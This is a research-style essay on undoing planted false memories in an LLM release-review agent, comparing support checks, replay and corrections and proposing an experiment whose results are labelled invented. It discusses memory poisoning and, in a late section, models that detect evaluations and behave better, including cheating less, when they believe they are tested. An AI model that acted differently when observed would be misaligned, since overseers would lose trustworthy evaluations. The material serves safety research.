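The support check gave more correct answers immediately after the repair than having a language model plan the repair, but fewer correct answers that lasted. That order depends on the model. The two approaches were about level with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the support check did better with Qwen3.6-27B. Rerunning everything possible gave the most durable repair but took about four times as many calls.

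The support check achieved little in this test. It raised the share of good memories preserved from 98.6% to 100%, but led to slightly fewer correct answers. Of 143 saved memories that might have needed removal, 141 passed the check, and the system set none aside. Even an unsupported memory stays in use unless it contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, a date or an identifier. The rule "Put the shipping date ahead of open warnings" contains no such detail, so it would probably stay in use.

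The type of fault also mattered. When an outdated memory had survived a failed update, 78.1% of the repaired cases went wrong again. When someone had planted a corrupted value, which is closer to the release example, 81% of cases recovered and none of those went wrong again. But the agent can often look up the correct version of a corrupted value, such as a price, and it can't look up the right balance of speed and caution.

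Under the stricter rule in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), a belief survives only if it never depended on the faulty premise or if the system can derive it again without that premise. The release agent would then have to rewrite its checklist from the test results and other clean records. This would take more computation, but it would also make the agent reconsider the order of the items, which the one-source check leaves unchanged.

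An agent could avoid the question of support by keeping no derived notes and rereading the original records each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared this approach with several ways of repairing memory, using hospital records and two 7-billion-parameter models. In 288 attempts, no method listed a drug that appeared only in a document the hospital had withdrawn. When a document that was still valid also supported a drug, agents that reread the records kept it in 37 of 40 cases. On short records, repairing only the affected notes used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens overall as rereading. Memory used fewer tokens than rereading everything once the records reached about 10,000 tokens and the agent used them repeatedly, but rereading only the relevant documents still used the fewest.

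The release agent could easily reread the test results and open warnings for each release. It would have a harder time relearning from months of history that the payments team's "minor" warnings tend to be serious.

### Replaying from before the record

The method that Yao and colleagues propose returns to a saved state from before the agent saw the unwanted item, then reruns the later steps without it. Let R_t be the agent's state after step t and o_t what it observes at that step. The model and its software together act as a function F:

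R_t = F(R_(t−1), o_t)

The item z first appears at step τ, and the session ends at step T. The control receives the same observations with z removed, and its state is R_t^(−z). The argument has four parts:

1. Before step τ the two agents are identical. They start in the same state and receive the same observations, so F gives the same result at each step up to τ − 1.
2. From step τ onwards, nobody can certify any stored state as clean. Each step reads the whole of the previous state, which z may have influenced. A note from a much later step may have nothing to do with z, but proving it would require tracing which parts of the state the model used.
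3. Replay produces the control's state. The saved state R_(τ−1) is also the control's state, by part 1. Each rerun step therefore starts where the control started and receives what the control received, so it ends where the control ended.
4. In the worst case, no exact method needs fewer steps. None of the stored states after τ − 1 matches the control's, and each use of F advances the control's history by one step. Getting from τ − 1 to T takes T − (τ − 1), or T − τ + 1, steps.

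If a session has T = 100 steps and the agent first reads the false record at step τ = 81, the experimenters can reuse the first 80 states and replay only 100 − 81 + 1 = 20 steps. If the agent reads the record at step 1, they have to replay all 100. The release agent read it before its first review, so the experimenters would have to rerun the whole week, although they would keep everything from earlier weeks.

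The lower limit applies to restoring the exact state, so a cheaper repair could still bring back the control's choices.

In the experiments, replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. Most of this reduction is possible without the new method, since a full reset that reused the server's ordinary cache for the start of the session recomputed only 202. The rest came from knowing which later turns were unrelated to the item. The researchers had made half of those turns unrelated and told the system which ones they were. When every later turn depended on the item, replay and the cached reset recomputed the same number of tokens.

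Replay matched the full reset in quality, leaked nothing and led to the same actions. With random sampling and the same random seeds, all 450 replayed outputs matched the reset's token for token. The proof already implies this match, so the result mostly confirms that the software works.

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, found a similar reduction in work in a small simulation with eight chains of tasks. Deleting all descendants of a planted instruction stopped the attack, but the agent then answered none of the later questions about harmless facts it had learned. Returning to an earlier state and rerunning everything after it preserved 75% of the harmless knowledge and took 17 model calls. Rerunning only the steps that had written affected memories preserved as much with 9 calls. But when the agent kept one rolling summary, with each version built on the last, rerunning only those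 steps was never safe, and the system always had to rerun everything. The release agent's weekly summaries are closer to that case.

### Where the release agent breaks the assumptions

The proof assumes reproducible decoding, which hosted models don't guarantee. Chu couldn't get exactly reproducible output even when running open models at temperature 0, but for a study of values this variation mostly adds noise. Yao and colleagues used different random seeds and detected no difference between replay and a full reset, though they note that this doesn't prove the two are equivalent. It would be a more serious problem if the provider had changed the model since the original week, because F itself would be different.

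The second assumption is that the replayed observations are the ones the control would have received. The experimenters can easily remove the false record from the input to each review because they know its exact wording. But the inbox also contains customers' messages about version 4.2, a release the control would have held back. If the experimenters leave these messages in, the replayed agent may decide to hold version 4.2 and then read complaints from people using it. If they take them out, they have to guess what customers would have written about a delay. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay doesn't cover human messages that would have been different.

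The third assumption, that nothing the agent did had lasting effects outside the agent, fails because customers already have the software. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats such effects separately. After someone retracts a belief, the system withdraws the beliefs that depended on it and marks summaries for rebuilding. It lists reversible actions as needing compensation and records irreversible ones as "leaked". Listing the actions doesn't undo them, so someone at the company would still have to contact customers or issue a fix.

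A perfect replay could make the agent worse at its job. The agent might remember holding back version 4.2 and plan more tests before shipping it, even though thousands of people already have it. The company would need to tell the agent what was shipped, and that information would again make it different from the control.

### Replacing the record with a correction

It takes less work to replace the false record with a memory that encourages caution, such as "Customers left after faulty releases. Check every open warning." This might return the agent's average level of caution to the control's 80%. But the old checklist would still influence the agent along with the new memory, and the two could affect different cases.

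Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, show how far a corrected memory can overshoot. An agent failed a task, then received feedback until its work was accepted. The researchers gave a related task to agents with the history of the failed attempt, with the full history including the correction, or with no history. In 100 insurance and consulting tasks, the agent succeeded 42 times without a history, 23 times with the failed one and 67 times with the corrected one. Applying the formula for the hysteresis ratio gives

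H = (42 − 67) / (42 − 23) ≈ −1.32

The correction more than undid the damage. Overshooting is welcome when the measure is task success, but an agent that exceeded its baseline caution by as much would hold back releases that the control would rightly approve. The reminder given to coding assistants after long sessions and the trusted evidence added to conversations about false claims also pushed some models past their baselines.

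Equal averages can hide the opposite problem. In a second set of 100 office tasks, agents succeeded 45 times with the failed history and 45 times with the corrected one, but the outcome changed in 20 tasks. If b cases change in one direction and c in the other, out of n, then

change in the average = (b − c)/n

share of cases changed = (b + c)/n

Here b and c are both 10, so the average didn't change, but 20% of the outcomes did. Some of those outcomes would probably have changed in a simple rerun.

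A correction can also cause a new error. In one of Zhang and Lin's tasks, the user asked for a valuation that discounted cash flows from the middle of each year. The corrected memory described a full-year method that a user had approved for an earlier task. The agent calculated both versions and submitted the full-year one, which was wrong. Agents with no memory, or with the uncorrected memory, submitted the right one. The release agent might similarly apply "check every open warning" to an urgent security fix and delay the fix over a spelling mistake in a menu.

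## An experiment that would measure the reversal of seeded values directly

The experiment proposed here would combine existing methods to test directly whether seeded values reverse. All of its results are invented.

### Seeding, working and removing

The agents would review releases for a simulated company and keep their own summaries, checklists and task logs. All would run on the same model with frozen weights and differ at the start in only one record. Never-seeded agents would get no record, seeded agents would get the false record about customers, and neutral agents would get a record of the same length and format that has no bearing on speed or caution, such as "Customers asked for notes by email and read them mostly on weekday mornings." This neutral record would serve the same purpose as the neutral memories that Dabas and colleagues used.

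Each group then reviews 0, 5 or 50 releases. The experimenters fix each release's hidden faults in advance, and the simulated customers follow set rules, so two agents that make the same decision about a release see the same result. An agent that approves more releases still collects different evidence from one that approves fewer, as it would in a real company.

At the end of the working period, the experimenters make six copies of each agent. They leave one copy alone and treat each of the other five differently: they delete the record, retract it, contradict it with the survey of loyal customers, delete it along with all its descendants, or reset the agent to its original state. This gives 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations, but the experimenters only have to run nine kinds of history. Because the copies share a history, one removal method can't look better than another just because its agents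 happened to have different experiences before the removal.

Never-seeded agents have no record to delete, but some of their copies should receive the retraction and the survey, because either could affect an agent that never read the false record.

A seeded agent must return to the control's level if its seeded memories are deleted before any reviews, or if both agents are fully reset. These two cases only check that the experiment is set up correctly.

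### Judgements, choices and unrelated conflicts

The experimenters would ask each agent which value matters more in a set of described cases, and separately observe what it does, because a model's answers and behaviour can differ. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a security test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

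In the release task, a delay should lose sales and an approval should risk a fault, because an agent that favours speed might still choose caution if caution had no downside. The test also needs tools with settings that biased memories can shift, or it could miss a change in values entirely. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 with settings that seemed likely to drift, such as a choice between "private" and "public". They then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and biased memories caused drift in 42 of the flagged ones but only 3 of the others.

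Other cases would test whether the shift generalises. They could include the internal payroll tool and two tasks from *Layered Mutability*, one involving a suspicious payment and one involving a supplier's contract. None should mention customers or offer a setting called "quick".

The experimenters should score the choices with a fixed rule wherever possible and keep the raw replies. In the secret-code test by Saleh and colleagues, the official score fell from 72 to 55 out of 76 when Qwen agents could save a recovered code again. All 76 raw replies contained the code, but a change in answer format lowered the score.

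The experimenters put each test question to a fresh copy of the agent and discard the copy after it answers, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. Otherwise the agent might save a note about choosing caution in the payroll case and follow it later. The simulated company has to be copied too, because approving a release changes it. The original agent, which never saw the questions, can then do ten more reviews before another round of questions, to see whether the residue fades or grows.

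### An invented set of results

The table shows how often seeded agents might choose caution in the release task. For simplicity, the never-seeded and neutral agents both choose it 80% of the time after any number of reviews.

| Removal | After 0 reviews | After 5 reviews | After 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deletion | 80 | 75 | 62 |
| Retraction | 66 | 64 | 58 |
| Contradiction | 84 | 78 | 67 |
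| Deletion of all descendants | 80 | 79 | 77 |
| Full reset | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Seeding produced a 30-point shift. The hysteresis ratio, which is the share of that shift that remains after the seeded memories are deleted, is 0 with no work, 0.17 (5/30) after 5 reviews, and 0.60 (18/30) after 50.

Retraction leaves a 14-point gap even when the agent has done no work. The agent has written nothing at that stage, so the gap must come from the record and the note it can still read.

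The 84% after contradiction should be compared with how often never-seeded agents choose caution after reading the same survey, not with 80%, which makes it look like an overshoot. If the never-seeded agents choose caution 88% of the time, the seeded agents are 4 points short of where the survey alone would have taken them.

Deleting all descendants after 50 reviews still leaves 3 points. The company has shipped different software, and the agent has lost notes that the never-seeded agent wrote and kept. The table doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the remaining 3 points.

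The other outcomes could change the interpretation. If the agents' stated judgements returned to 80% while their decisions stayed at 62%, a questionnaire would not have detected the remaining effect. If they chose caution 79% of the time in the payroll case, a false belief about customers would explain the gap better than a changed value would.

### Swapping one component at a time

To find the source of the 18-point gap that remains when seeded memories are deleted after 50 reviews, the experimenters can pair each seeded agent with a never-seeded agent that received the same releases, then move one component at a time between them: the summary, the checklist (a skill), the task log or the environment (the state of the simulated company). They do this in both directions because adding a seeded component to a never-seeded agent can have a different effect from replacing it in a seeded one.

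| Component | Caution after adding it to the never-seeded agent | Points lost from 80 | Caution after replacing it in the seeded agent | Points regained from 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 78 | 2 | 68 | 6 |
| Checklist | 72 | 8 | 74 | 12 |
| Task log | 77 | 3 | 65 | 3 |
| Environment | 79 | 1 | 63 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | | 22 |

Neither total is 18, because the summary and the checklist strengthen each other. The checklist puts the shipping date first, and the summary supplies a reason for doing so. Suppose that adding both costs 14 points. Their interaction is

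14 − 2 − 8 = 4 points

Adding components separately misses those 4 points, and replacing them separately counts them twice. Averaging the two directions gives 4 points for the summary, 10 for the checklist, 3 for the log and 1 for the environment, which add up to 18. These averages are exact only if no more than two components interact at once. If three or more do, the experimenters need to test all 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

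Components can also duplicate each other. If the summary and the log both contain the claim about customers, replacing only one of them might regain nothing, and it would be wrong to conclude that neither matters.

After a swap, the mixed agent's log may list version 4.2 as shipped when the simulated company never shipped it. This mismatch could itself make the agent cautious. Swapping components between two never-seeded agents would show how large that effect is.

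### How many agents the experiment needs

Suppose the experimenters want to distinguish a 75% rate of caution from the control's 80%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent trials in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

Detecting an 18-point gap would take only about 96 trials per arm, but detecting the 3-point gap from the task log would take about 2,940. Attributing the residue to its sources therefore requires many more trials than detecting it.

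To show that the agents returned to baseline, the experimenters have to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as a return, then test whether the true gap is smaller than that. Failing to find a difference isn't enough. If the limit is 5 percentage points in either direction and the true rate is 80% in both arms, the test needs about 1,100 trials per arm.

A trial here is a whole agent history. One agent may write a checklist that strongly favours speed, and all its later answers will depend on it. Asking that agent 1,000 questions measures the checklist's effect very precisely but gives almost no information about how often agents write one like it. Saleh and colleagues followed the same principle by calculating uncertainty across user profiles rather than repeated queries.

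Several questions per history still help a little. If each agent answers m questions and the correlation between answers from the same history is ρ, the number of histories needed is about

1,090 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the experiment needs about 365 histories per arm. Even unlimited questions would only reduce that to about 327. Running 365 histories for each of the nine kinds takes roughly 60,000 simulated reviews, not counting the test questions.

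The experimenters should also vary the seeded record, since testing hundreds of agents with one sentence about customers would reveal little about other values or wordings. They should name the main comparison in advance, because 54 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about three false positives even if nothing had any effect. The natural choice is to compare agents whose seeded record is deleted after 50 reviews with the never-seeded control, using their choices in the release task.

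### When the agent knows it is in a test

A model that recognises the experiment may act cautiously because it is being tested, even though its notes would still make it hasty in ordinary work. The experiment would then overstate how far its values had recovered.

AI models now commonly recognize that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) latest evidence is in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

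Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. For Mythos 5.2's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during an audit. In 43% of transcripts, signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card barely addresses how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

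Other evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can make its behaviour look better than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. In a quick and tentative test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

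Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

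That finding is a particular problem for retraction. A note saying that someone planted a false record in favour of speed practically tells the agent what the experiment measures, and agents whose record was silently deleted get no such hint. In the invented results, retraction after 50 reviews left the agents at 58% caution. Suppose that is their true rate, but the note leads 40% of them to recognise the test and choose caution 90% of the time. The measured rate would be

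0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 90% ≈ 71%

The hysteresis ratio would appear to be 0.30 when it was really 0.73, and retraction would seem to work better than deletion.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested wouldn't solve this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Choosing less aware models may not help for long either. Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

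The experimenters could word the retraction as an ordinary correction, such as "the customer figures came from a faulty import", and build the test cases from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an approach that starts from real conversations with identifying details removed.

To measure directly how much of the agents' behavior is a response to being tested, researchers can tell some agents in every arm the experiment's true objective, tell others a false one and tell the rest nothing. If retracting the seeded memories restores caution only in agents that were told the true objective, the apparent recovery is mostly a response to being tested.

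### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Only the record itself matters | Deletion returns the agents to the control's level after 0, 5 and 50 reviews |
| The influence persists in the agent's notes | The gap after deletion grows with the number of reviews, and replacing the summary and checklist closes it |
| The influence persists in the agent's experience | Adding the seeded agent's log and environment to a never-seeded agent reproduces the gap |
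| The model keeps responding to withdrawn text | Retraction leaves a gap even with no reviews, but deletion doesn't |
| Any added text has this effect | Neutral agents show the same gap as seeded ones |
| The agent has a false belief about customers | The gap appears in customer releases but not in the payroll case |
| The agent's values have changed | The gap also appears in the payroll case and other unrelated conflicts |
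| Trained tendencies take over again | Ordinary work changes the control, but seeded agents return to the level they had before working |
| Test awareness explains the recovery | Recovery depends on what the agents know about the test's objective |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, a checklist might preserve a changed value while test awareness hides part of its effect.

The seeding might also fail. If seeded agents stay near 80% caution while the record is in place, there is no shift to reverse, and the experimenters would need a more persuasive record or a different model to test removal.
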